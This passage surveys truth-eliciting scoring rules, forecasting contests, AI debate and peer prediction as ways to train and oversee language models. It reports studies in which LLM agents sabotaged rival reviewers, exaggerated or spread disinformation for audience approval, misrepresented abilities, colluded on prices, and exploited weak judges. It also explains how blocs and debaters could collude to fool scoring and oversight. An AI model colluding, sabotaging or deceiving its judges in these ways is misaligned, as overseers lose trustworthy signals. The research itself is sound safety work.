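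The bloc can do slightly better by feigning ignorance and also predicting 1%. This lowers the group's prediction and raises each member's information score to ln(0.2/0.01), or 3.0. Each member loses 0.43 for the bad prediction, which leaves 2.57. The scores are the same whether the bloc's answer is true or false, and whether the 20 respondents are 20 people or one person with 20 accounts.

Once outsiders learn to predict 20%, the bloc's answer is no longer more common than predicted, so its information score falls to zero. The bloc can then switch to another answer that nobody expects, which is easier when a question has many possible answers.

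### Using surprise to choose an answer

In a 2017 *Nature* paper, Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same idea to choose between answers. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say "yes" when the average prediction was 75%. "No" then has 35% support against a predicted 25%, so the rule correctly picks "no". This works because people who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, while people who think it is Philadelphia have little reason to expect disagreement.

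The rule can therefore pick a well-informed minority's answer over a mistaken majority's, but it can also pick the bloc's. In the example above, the bloc's answer has 20% support against an average prediction of 4.8%, so the rule picks it over the answer that 80% gave, which a majority vote would have chosen.

Prelec and Seung had earlier used BTS scores themselves to pick answers, and in their experiments the scores identified the truth better than majority rule did, according to Radanovic and Faltings (2013) in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists projects on artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. Although Prelec's proof is for very large populations, the method has also worked in experiments with 30 to 50 people. Honesty scored highest in a separate test of manipulation, but the experimenters did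 not explain the formula to participants, and most of the manipulations were hypothetical. Such a test cannot show how people would behave if they understood the formula and could form a bloc.

### Groups too small for the original formula

The group size needed to make honesty the best strategy depends on the respondents' beliefs, which the centre doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows how the method fails with three respondents. In its example, the state of the world is good with 70% probability. Respondents receive a "high" signal 80% of the time in the good state and 10% of the time in the bad one. A respondent with a high signal thinks there is a 76% chance that another respondent has one too.

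Prelec's formula for finite groups leaves out the respondent being scored and one other, so only one report remains here. It then adds one imaginary "high" report and one imaginary "low" report so that no share is zero. If the remaining report is "high", the share of high reports counts as two thirds, which is below the 76% that this respondent predicted. "High" therefore seems less common than predicted even when everyone reports it. A respondent with a high signal expects a total score of −0.45 for reporting it honestly and +0.30 for claiming a low signal. The score also has no lower limit for respondents who predict 0% or 100%.

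Witkowski and Parkes's robust version works for questions with two answers and at least three respondents. To score the first respondent's answer, the centre takes the second respondent's prediction and shifts it up if the first said "high" or down if the first said "low". The shift equals the prediction's distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, so a prediction of 34% becomes 68% after "high" and 0% after "low". The centre then scores the shifted prediction against the third respondent's answer, using a quadratic rule like the Brier rule.

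The shift works because the first respondent's signal adds to what the second respondent knew. Someone with a high signal who learned that the second respondent predicted 34% would put the chance somewhat higher. Under a quadratic rule, the forecast closer to a respondent's belief always has the better expected score. In the same example, an honest "high" earns 0.79 on average and a false "low" earns 0.66. The centre scores each respondent's prediction separately by the same rule.

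The robust version, however, brings back the reward for unanimity that zero-sum BTS had removed. In the standard example, honest agents earn about 1.54 on average from the two scores together. If everyone says "true" and predicts that everyone will, each agent earns 2, the highest possible score.

Radanovic and Faltings extended the robust approach to questions with more than two answers. A respondent whose answer matches a peer's earns 1 divided by the share that the peer predicted for that answer, plus a separate score for the respondent's own prediction. Honest answers earn exactly 1 on average. Misreports earn less if beliefs are "self-predicting", meaning that a respondent who observes x thinks it more likely that a peer observed x than it would after observing anything else. In their example with three possible values, a respondent who observes 0 expects 1 for reporting it and 0.67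 or 0.60 for reporting the others. They also proved that some such condition is necessary, because with three or more possible answers, no scheme that scores answers and predictions separately can make honesty an equilibrium for every set of beliefs.

Dividing by a prediction lets blocs inflate their scores. If two members give the same answer and both predict it at 1%, each earns 100 when the centre pairs them, a hundred times the honest average. If the centre pairs respondents at random and the bloc makes up a fifth of a large group, its members still average about 20. The penalty for a bad prediction is tiny by comparison under the quadratic rule that Radanovic and Faltings use.

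### Dropping the prediction

Predicting how a whole group will answer is a burden, especially when there are many possible answers. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) replaces the respondents' predictions with a public record R of how often each answer has occurred so far. A respondent whose answer x matches a peer's earns C/R(x), where C is a constant, and otherwise earns nothing. Matching on a rare answer therefore pays more than matching on a common one.

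When 90% of claims are true and agents are honest, the public record settles at 74% "true" answers and 26% "false". An agent whose signal is "false" estimates a 38% chance that its peer will also answer "false". With C = 1, it therefore expects a reward of 0.38/0.26 = 1.48 for answering "false" and 0.62/0.74 = 0.83 for answering "true".

The scheme works only if the public record is close to what respondents believed before they looked, and if each observation raises the probability of that same observation by a larger factor than it raises any other. Faltings and colleagues also assume that respondents take part once and do not collude. If all of them agreed to say "false" in this example, each would earn 1/0.26 = 3.85 at first, compared with 1.17 for a group of honest agents. The payment would fall towards 1 as the record filled with "false", and the group could then profit by switching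 to "true".

### The truth serum as a training reward

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses BTS to train a language model against sycophancy, the habit of adapting answers to what a user seems to believe. The model generates 64 answers to a single prompt, and these are treated as the respondents. Each answer includes "true" or "false" and a percentage. The reward in GRPO is the BTS score with equal weights. These scores add up to zero, so the group average that GRPO uses as its baseline is zero, and every answer with a positive score becomes more likely.

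The training data were 800 true/false questions, each preceded by a user's opinion. In one, a user from La Paz says they have heard that La Paz is the capital of Bolivia, and the question is whether Sucre is. Mytsyk and colleagues tested on another 100 questions, asking each with and without the user's opinion and counting how often the answer changed. For SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, the share of changed answers fell from 23% to 4% after training. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the opinion was included and fell by two percentage points when it was not.

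Two theorems explain why this might work. When the others report honestly, the best prediction to give with any answer, at equal weights, is the honest one, whatever the size of the group. If predictions account for the sycophantic answers, those answers are not surprising, and in large groups they earn less on average than honest ones. This last result holds only on average across questions. Mytsyk and colleagues give a case in which 90% of the model's honest answers would match the user's opinion but predictions stay near 50%. Always siding with the user then earns an information score of 0.59, while answering honestly earns 0.37. They consider this the least harmful kind of exception, because the model already agrees with the user.

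The theorems also don't prove that training will reduce sycophancy, because they compare average rewards and don't describe how the model changes with each update. Early in training, before predictions have adjusted, a cluster of answers that side with the user can be more common than predicted and earn a reward, as the bloc does in the example above. Sycophancy rose for a while in four of the five runs that used some form of BTS. It fell steadily at first in a run that rewarded correct answers, but there was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance.

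The reward is meant to get the model to report its beliefs, which can be wrong. A confidently mistaken model would learn to keep its wrong answer when a user disagrees, even if the user is right.

### Which part of the reward does the work

Mytsyk and colleagues retrained the model with different weights on the two scores. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when the model gives only an answer at test time.

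| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, equal weights | −19.0 | +13 |
| Both scores, double weight on prediction | −21.0 | +16 |
| Both scores, double weight on information | −14.0 | +12 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Correct answers, from an answer key | −18.0 | +17 |

Full BTS reduced sycophancy about as much as a reward based on the correct answers. The prediction score alone produced much of the improvement, which the theory does not explain, since that score ignores which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. The training prompt announces a reward for answers that are more common than expected, and this wording alone may have changed the model's behaviour. Alternatively, responses that predict well may also tend to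 give the answers that the information score favours.

They then compared BTS with three related rewards. One, a randomised form of robust BTS, keeps the group's total reward fixed, so unanimity can't raise it. The next table gives the change in the share of answers that the user's opinion altered, in percentage points.

| Reward | Prompt asks for an answer only | Prompt also asks for a prediction |
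|---|---|---|
| BTS | −19.0 | −18.5 |
| Robust BTS | +11.3 | +0.5 |
| Randomised robust BTS | +0.2 | −3.6 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | −24.0 |

BTS and Peer Truth Serum did better than Robust BTS, although their guarantees are weaker. Robust BTS makes honesty an equilibrium in any group of three or more, whereas BTS needs a large group and Peer Truth Serum needs conditions that Mytsyk and colleagues did not check. In their experiment, the public record consisted of the model's own earlier answers, whereas Faltings and colleagues had one-time respondents in mind. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the bonus for rare answers matters most, because both successful rewards have one and both unsuccessful rewards lack it. Their other explanation is noise, since Robust BTS scores each answer against just two others, while BTS uses all 64. The prediction score succeeded on its own, which counts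 against the conjecture because that score includes no bonus for rare answers.

The headline figures come from one run on one model. On the same true/false test, the share of changed answers rose by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It fell by 9.2 points for Phi-3-mini, but only in a version of the model that the researchers picked by hand. A second test used five-turn conversations in which the user keeps objecting. After training, all five models kept their answers for longer, by an average of 0.18 to 1.04 turns, and the change was statistically significant for three of them.

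A simpler method did better where correct answers were available. Training SmolLM3-3B on examples that pair users' opinions with the right answers cut the share of changed answers to 1%, using about one eightieth of the computation. BTS is therefore mainly of interest for questions without an answer key, but these experiments used questions with known answers.

### Runs that collapsed

Two runs ended with the model giving the same answer whatever the user said. One rewarded SmolLM3-3B with the information score alone, and the other rewarded Phi-3-mini with full BTS. A model that always says "true" never changes its answer under pressure, so it gets a perfect score on the sycophancy measure. The failure is visible only in its accuracy, which is about 50% on a balanced set of questions. The automatic procedure for choosing the best version of the model used only changed answers, so it chose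 a collapsed version in both cases. For Phi-3-mini, Mytsyk and colleagues overrode that choice by consulting the answer key, although the method is supposed to work without one.

BTS does not push a model out of this state. If the model gives the same answer in all 64 responses and predicts full agreement, every score is zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Before that point, the responses can agree while the predictions underestimate that agreement. In one training group, 62 of 64 responses called a stereotype about the people of Cape Verde false, but in the two responses that Mytsyk and colleagues print, the model predicted that only 40% to 43% of people would say so. "False" was therefore surprisingly common and earned a clearly positive information score. It was also the right answer, but the reward would have been the same if it had been wrong.

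Wrong answers can also benefit, as another training group shows. The question was whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user insisted that the capital was Erdenet. In three sampled responses, the model's reasoning identifies Ulaanbaatar as the capital, but the final answer is "false". Two of the responses predict that 95% of people will say "true", and the third predicts 50%. If these three made up the whole group, each would receive an information score of 2.23 for answering "false". After the prediction penalties, the first two would score −0.77 and the third +1.54. Training would then reinforce the third response, including its wrong answer, because its prediction was closest to the group's unanimous answer of "false".

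The prompt adds to the difficulty because the model must predict what percentage of people on Earth would say "true", but the reward compares that prediction with the 64 samples. A model could correctly predict how people would answer and still lose points. Mytsyk and colleagues treat the human percentage as a stand-in for the group's, but did not check how close the two were.

### What the theorem on coordinated groups covers

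Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that a group cannot raise its average information score by agreeing on a rule for turning signals into answers. In the standard example, honest answers earn 0.126 on average in a large group. A rule that hides part of the signal earns less, and a constant answer earns zero. Basing answers on a shared feature, such as the number of letters in the claim, defeats the multi-task schemes but earns an information score of zero here. Every agent judging the same claim sees the same number of letters, so they all give the same answer and can predict it exactly.

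The theorem assumes that every agent follows the same rule, so it does not cover the bloc of 20 in a group of 100. This assumption is reasonable for samples from one model but not for a group of agents with different operators. The theorem also requires each agent to randomise independently and to submit its best prediction. Suppose all the agents copy a single coin flip and each predicts 50%. Each agent's information score is then ln 2, or 0.69, more than five times what an honest agent gets. The prediction score cancels this entirely when the two scores have equal weight, but not when the information score is the only reward.

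The result holds exactly only in the limit of an infinitely large group. Mytsyk and colleagues treat 64 samples as an approximation, because the group size at which honesty becomes the best policy depends on beliefs that nobody can measure.

Like the multi-task rules, the Bayesian truth serum does not penalize inversion. If every agent reports the opposite of its signal and adjusts its predictions to match, the scores are the same as for honesty. To prevent this, Mytsyk and colleagues rely on starting with a model that already follows instructions and so reports close to honestly. To reach full inversion, the model would have to pass through mixtures of honest and inverted reports, which carry less information and earn lower information scores.

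## Competitive scores, tournaments and adversarial debate

The Bayesian truth serum scores respondents without an answer key, and one respondent's gain is another's loss. Other competitive schemes rely on something outside the group to decide who did best, such as the outcome of an event, an audience, or a judge.

### Scoring forecasters against their peers

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. Let pᵢ be the probability that forecaster i gives an event, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With n forecasters and a proper scoring rule s, the payment is

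s(pᵢ, x) − [1/(n − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(pⱼ, x).

No forecaster can influence the second term, so reporting honestly remains the best strategy whatever the others report. The payments always sum to zero, so the centre can reward good forecasters at the expense of bad ones without spending anything.

The quadratic rule, 1 − (x − p)², is a convenient choice of s, and is the Brier rule on a different scale. In the standard example, two agents with opposite signals give a claim probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the claim is true, they score 0.96 and 0.36, and the competitive score in effect transfers 0.60 from the second agent to the first. If the claim is false, the transfer is reversed. GRPO similarly subtracts the group mean from each reward, which gives (n − 1)/n times the competitive score.

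As with the Bayesian truth serum, the fixed total stops the whole group from profiting together, but not a bloc within it.

### The profit from averaging

If two forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.6 and 0.8, and the centre pays each its quadratic score, they can earn more together by both reporting 0.7.

| Reports | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.84 + 0.96 = 1.80 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
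| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.91 + 0.91 = 1.82 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 |

Their total rises by 0.02 whatever the weather. For m forecasters whose reports average p̄,

Σ(x − pᵢ)² = m(x − p̄)² + Σ(pᵢ − p̄)².

The left side is the group's total penalty. The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree and does not depend on x. When they all report the average, this term disappears and the rest of the penalty stays the same. Here that reduces the total penalty by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A side payment can then leave both forecasters better off. If it rains, the first forecaster's score rises by 0.07 and the second's falls by 0.05, so if the first transfers 0.06 to the second, each gains 0.01.

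SangIn Chun and Ross Shachter called this kind of sure profit arbitrage, and showed in 2011 that it exists under every strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes honesty the only best report) whenever the forecasters disagree, although the best common report is not always the simple average. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) note in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* that competitive scores are vulnerable too. Suppose a third, honest forecaster joins the pair above and the centre uses Kilgour and Gerchak's rule. The pair's agreement raises their average score by 0.01. The centre subtracts that average from the third forecaster's score, so the third forecaster loses 0.01 and the pair gains it. A bloc of m forecasters among n keeps (n − m)/(n − 1) of the profit from averaging, which is eight ninths for a pair among ten and nothing if everyone joins.

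*Strictly proper mechanisms with cooperating players*, a doctoral thesis by Chun (2011), showed under simple assumptions that each member of such a bloc does best to reveal its beliefs honestly to the bloc if the other members do, so internal dishonesty need not break the bloc up. The forecasters don't have to know one another. Freeman and colleagues point out that an intermediary could collect honest forecasts, submit the average in every forecaster's name and keep the difference.

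The centre loses information when agents collude. In the standard example, two agents with opposite signals gain 0.18 by both reporting 0.5, and the centre cannot tell them from two agents who never read the claim. It also cannot reliably infer the agents' beliefs from their reports, because many different reports are profitable. In the rain example, any common report between about 0.684 and 0.707 yields a sure profit, and Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, note that blocs can also profit from reports that differ. As a result, the centre cannot learn which forecasters deserve more weight in future.

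### Payments that remove the sure profit

Freeman and colleagues designed a payment that depends on everyone's reports. If T is the sum of all n reports minus n/2, forecaster i receives

Tᵏ + k(x − pᵢ)Tᵏ⁻¹,

where k is an even number. A bloc's total payment then depends only on the sum of its members' reports, so replacing 0.6 and 0.8 with two reports of 0.7 changes nothing. Raising the sum earns the bloc more if the event happens but less if it doesn't, and lowering it does the reverse. Honesty is still each forecaster's only best report.

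The proof requires every report to be between ε and 1 − ε, and k to exceed (n + 2)/(2ε). With five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k must exceed 35, and some payments could exceed $10¹³. The centre can scale all the payments down, but forecasters whose reports average about one half would then earn almost nothing whatever they said.

A more practical scheme doesn't require every misreport to lose the forecaster money. Freeman and colleagues pay each forecaster $1 for being on the right side of 50%, plus a small fraction of the score of the group's median forecast. No bloc can guarantee itself a profit, and honesty never does worse than misreporting. But a forecaster who changes a report from 0.9 to 0.7 loses nothing unless that moves the median, so forecasters have little incentive to be precise.

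Neyman and Roughgarden later found a payment that is strictly proper, allows any report and rules out arbitrage. Each forecaster receives its own quadratic score minus (m − 1)² times the score of the others' average forecast, where m is now the total number of forecasters, plus an adjustment that closes a loophole at extreme reports. Blocs can still profit on average if they accept some risk. For example, if three forecasters all think an event is 50% likely, they can each raise their expected payment by 1.5 if all three declare it certain. This matters for models in training because training responds to average rewards, so a gain does not have to be certain to be reinforced.

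### Why a single prize distorts forecasts

Many contests pay only the winner, which gives even a forecaster acting alone a reason to misreport. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it reports 0.95 instead, its expected score falls, but it wins if the event happens, which it thinks is 80% likely. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) found that forecasters who want to beat a rival typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. A reward based on pairwise wins, like the one in *ArenaRL*, carries a similar risk because it records who did better but not by how much.

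Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games, held on the data-science platform Kaggle, by modelling the other entrants as well as the games. Landgraf then chose the submission most likely to finish in the top five. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best forecaster can have a reason to report more moderate beliefs than it holds, however many events the contest includes. But two contestants stay roughly truthful if they are uncertain enough about the outcomes and each other's ability.

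Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make every misreport costly if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results, whereas a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports. Their alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition (ELF), chooses the winner by lottery. Forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − the average score of the others).

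This turns Kilgour and Gerchak's payment into a chance of winning. In the example above, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it honestly reports 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if it reports 0.95. Honest reporting is best, but the outcome is almost random. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. A second version holds a lottery for each event and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 1 as independent events accumulate, but honest reporting is now guaranteed to be best only if forecasters treat the events as unrelated. The lotteries do not stop collusion, since two forecasters who plan to share the prize can still improve their combined chance of winning by averaging their reports.

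The lotteries also need far more events. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the number grows with n log n, compared with log n for a traditional contest among honest forecasters. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) matched the lower rate with a method that keeps reports approximately truthful. That method also adds randomness, and Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant contest that has used either it or the lotteries. They propose scoring each forecaster, without a lottery, against the combination of the other forecasts that best fits past outcomes, which is less subject to luck than a single result. On real forecasting data, this predicted later performance better than the usual ranking did. They did not prove that their method makes honesty optimal, and their theory assumes that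 forecasters' errors are independent.

### Rivalry and sabotage

Competitors can sabotage each other when they mark each other's work, whereas in a contest with a public outcome, one forecaster cannot make another's forecast look worse than it was. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates scientific conferences in which each participant both submits papers and reviews rivals' papers. Language models made the decisions in 90 of these conferences. Fifty agents took part in ten rounds, including two rings of five that tried to maximise their joint acceptances. A reviewer could lower a rival's score by two levels, at a 1% risk of an audit.

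DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents in rings took 75% to 80% of their chances to sabotage outsiders, compared with 12% to 20% for agents outside the rings. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30% to 32% and 11% to 13%. Part of this gap is rational, because pushing a rival's paper below the cut-off frees a place, and a ring of five is five times as likely to benefit as a lone saboteur with the same number of papers in contention. But when Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own acceptances, DeepSeek members still sabotaged 39% of the time, against 12% for others. A simulated agent that calculated its best move showed no such effect. Competitive marking can therefore lead to more sabotage than incentives alone would explain.

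Competing for an audience can reward exaggeration. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated readers chose between pairs of messages, and training reinforced the ones that most readers preferred. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to be truthful. Some of the relative increases were large because the starting rates were low. For example, misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Disinformation in that model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but it fell in the other model's posts. Both messages in each pair came from the same model, so the experiment shows the effect of training for audience approval more than of rivalry between agents.

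*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) added rivalry through the prompt alone, telling four leading models that only one could win a group discussion and that the losers would be "removed from the platform". On hard search questions, accuracy fell from 24% to 20%. On persuasive essays, which had no right answer, the factuality score fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the models boasted and attacked each other more. An impartial judge who commented after each round reduced the boasting and attacks and partly restored factuality, but accuracy on the search questions dropped to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses that such searches need.

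Competition rewards dishonesty in some settings but not in others. In the tournament that *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes, the winning models behaved safely. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Much depends on whether whoever chooses the winner can check what competitors say, and debate is meant to get the competitors to do that checking.

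### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a judge decides which is right. If the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, the reward is relative and zero-sum, and it depends on the judge's verdict instead of a known outcome. The judge can be a person or a weaker model.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, which are too many for the judge to add. Each debater states a total for the first half and a total for the second. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and they can split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the general result that, with optimal debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows moderately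 with the size of the problem) can answer any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

### Whether opposed rewards prevent collusion

Agents rewarded for agreeing with each other can both gain by colluding, but two debaters cannot, because their rewards add up to zero. If the debaters agree to ignore the flaws in each other's arguments, either can win by pointing one out. This requires that the debater can find a flaw, that the judge will recognise it, and that neither debater wants anything except to win.

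Opposed rewards make a truce between debaters unstable, but a truce doesn't lower the average reward of evenly matched debaters, which is zero whether they fight or hold back. Repeating the debate doesn't stabilize the truce without some outside benefit, because a debater that breaks it wins once and can still expect to average zero afterwards. Holding back might bring each debater a benefit of g per debate, because it saves effort or because both want to hide something from the judge. If another debate follows with probability δ, and breaking the truce ends it for good, then keeping the truce is worth g/(1 − δ) in total and breaking it is worth 1, the reward for a single win. The truce can therefore last if g is at least 1 − δ. For example, a benefit of 0.1 is enough if the chance of another debate is at least 90%.

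In pricing experiments, agents have colluded over repeated rounds, as in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026). But two sellers can both profit from high prices, so these results apply to debate only if the debaters also share some interest.

Copies of one model may share such an interest. During training, one copy's win is the other's loss, so the model's average reward is zero however it debates. Training can still improve the model because the algorithm reinforces winning arguments. But a model that considered both sides together would have no reason to prefer a contest to a truce, and copies that reason alike can coordinate without communicating. In one test from *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, four copies of a model set identical prices until the researchers made the copies' choices random. Using different models may not prevent coordination.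 *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that mixing models does not reliably disrupt price collusion, and that pairs of the same model do not collude more strongly by becoming more alike.

Even without colluding, debaters can fail to oppose each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and required each to stick to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

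No reward can make a debater expose an error that it also believes. If two debaters in the standard example make exactly the same errors, neither will challenge the 20% of false claims that both accept. A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long and tangled that neither side can find the flaw. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed limiting such obfuscated arguments with a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability of each. Their guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Even when a debater finds the flaw, the judge may be biased against the right answer. Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse jury might help.

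### What debate does for judges

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people and several language models as judges of claims about little-known science and technology. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. For single human judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Hearing one expert argue for one side did not help. If single judges' verdicts set the debaters' rewards, with 1 point gained for a win and 1 lost for a loss, the honest side would earn only 0.15 points per debate on average (0.576 − 0.424). Groups of people using weighted votes did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

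Results for AI judges were mixed. In tests without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. No panel of AI judges improved significantly, even with more members. In panels of copies of one model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it.

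*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate on programming and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge's labels were more accurate when it heard the critic as well as the proposer, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The critic was free to agree, and both models could win, so the benefit came from an independent check rather than from opposed rewards.

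None of these debaters trained on the judge's verdicts, so the experiments do not show whether a zero-sum reward would make models more honest or just more persuasive. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train debaters. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in math, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate exploited their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

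## Peer prediction among language models, and the problem of shared errors

Debate helps only if the judge can recognise a flaw when one side points it out. Qiu and colleagues give the weak model an easier job than marking answers right or wrong. It predicts one model's answer with and without reading another's, and the reward depends on how much the reading improved the prediction.

### A weak model as predictor

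Each round has a source, a target and an expert. The source and the target are two models that answered the same question separately. The expert, which may be much weaker than either, gives the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source then earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Every participant acts as the source for every other, and its total score is summed over all targets and experts. Each participant gives only one answer, which is used as both source and target, so it can't save its effort for the rounds in which it is the source. The method is Miller and colleagues' peer prediction, except that a language model supplies the probabilities instead of the centre, and the score subtracts a baseline for what the expert could predict alone.

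In the standard example, an expert that knows the set-up gives a 50% chance that the target says "true". It revises this to 68% if the source reports "true" and to 32% if the source reports "false". The source earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the two reports match and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if they differ. When both report honestly, the source earns 0.066 on average, which is the 0.096 bits of Shannon information converted to natural logarithms. A source that inverts its signal while the target is honest earns −0.21 on average.

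With language models, the expert estimates the probability of a full written answer, including the reasoning. Its prompt shows three earlier questions with answers from "Alice" (the source) and "Bob" (the target), followed by the new question and Alice's answer to it. The program then feeds in Bob's real answer and records the probability the expert assigns to it.

In a talk, Qiu and colleagues explained the intuition by asking how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. The people who set this question for an American college entrance exam in 1982 got it wrong. As with the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know the right answer can also foresee the common mistake, so better-informed people should be better at predicting others' answers.

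### What the theorems require

The first theorem assumes that the agents and experts start from the same beliefs about how everyone will answer, and that each agent's report depends only on its own answer. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. Agents who always say "true" receive no reward in equilibrium, because the expert accounts for their strategy and predicts "true" without help. If the expert kept expecting honest reports, these agents would receive 0.31 every time, more than four times the average reward for honesty. Showing the expert some of the target's earlier answers gives it a chance to detect the pattern.

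The second theorem lets beliefs differ, provided that all the agents draw them from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can gain more than ε by lying if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

[16(I + L)/ε] × ln[(I + L)/ε + A/δ].

Here A is the number of possible answers, I limits how far one answer can shift the probability of another, and L limits how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ, both on a logarithmic scale. In the standard example, where I is about 0.45, the formula requires about 560 participants and 560 experts, even with L = 0 and with ε and δ both at 0.05. That ε is already three quarters of the reward for honesty. For written answers of up to 1,024 characters, the same settings would require roughly 700,000 of each. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so support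 for the method comes more from its results than from this theorem.

### Training and testing with small experts

Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it without an answer key. Four copies of the original model, one with instructions to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 fields. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about a sixtieth of the size. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question formed 120,000 training pairs, which were used to train the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on scores from a judge with 7 billion parameters did.

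The test was fairly gentle because three of the four copies were honest. The scoring also happened only once, before training, so the model could not find new answers that exploited the score. The same training changed an undamaged Llama little. The experiment therefore shows that the score can repair a model that has learned to deceive, but not that it can make an honest model more accurate.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants in each test were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and only their prompts differed. The scores separated them better when the expert was much smaller than the participants, including when the participants were more than 100 times its size. Direct marks from a judge did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. The trend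 held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. They argue that a strong expert can largely work out the answer alone, whereas a weak one has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms the weak expert's predictions more and is penalized more.

Size is not a reliable guide for every pair of models, however. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-3B, an expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions. With copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%, which is below chance.

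### Where the scores go wrong

Separating honest models from deceptive ones is easier than separating right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

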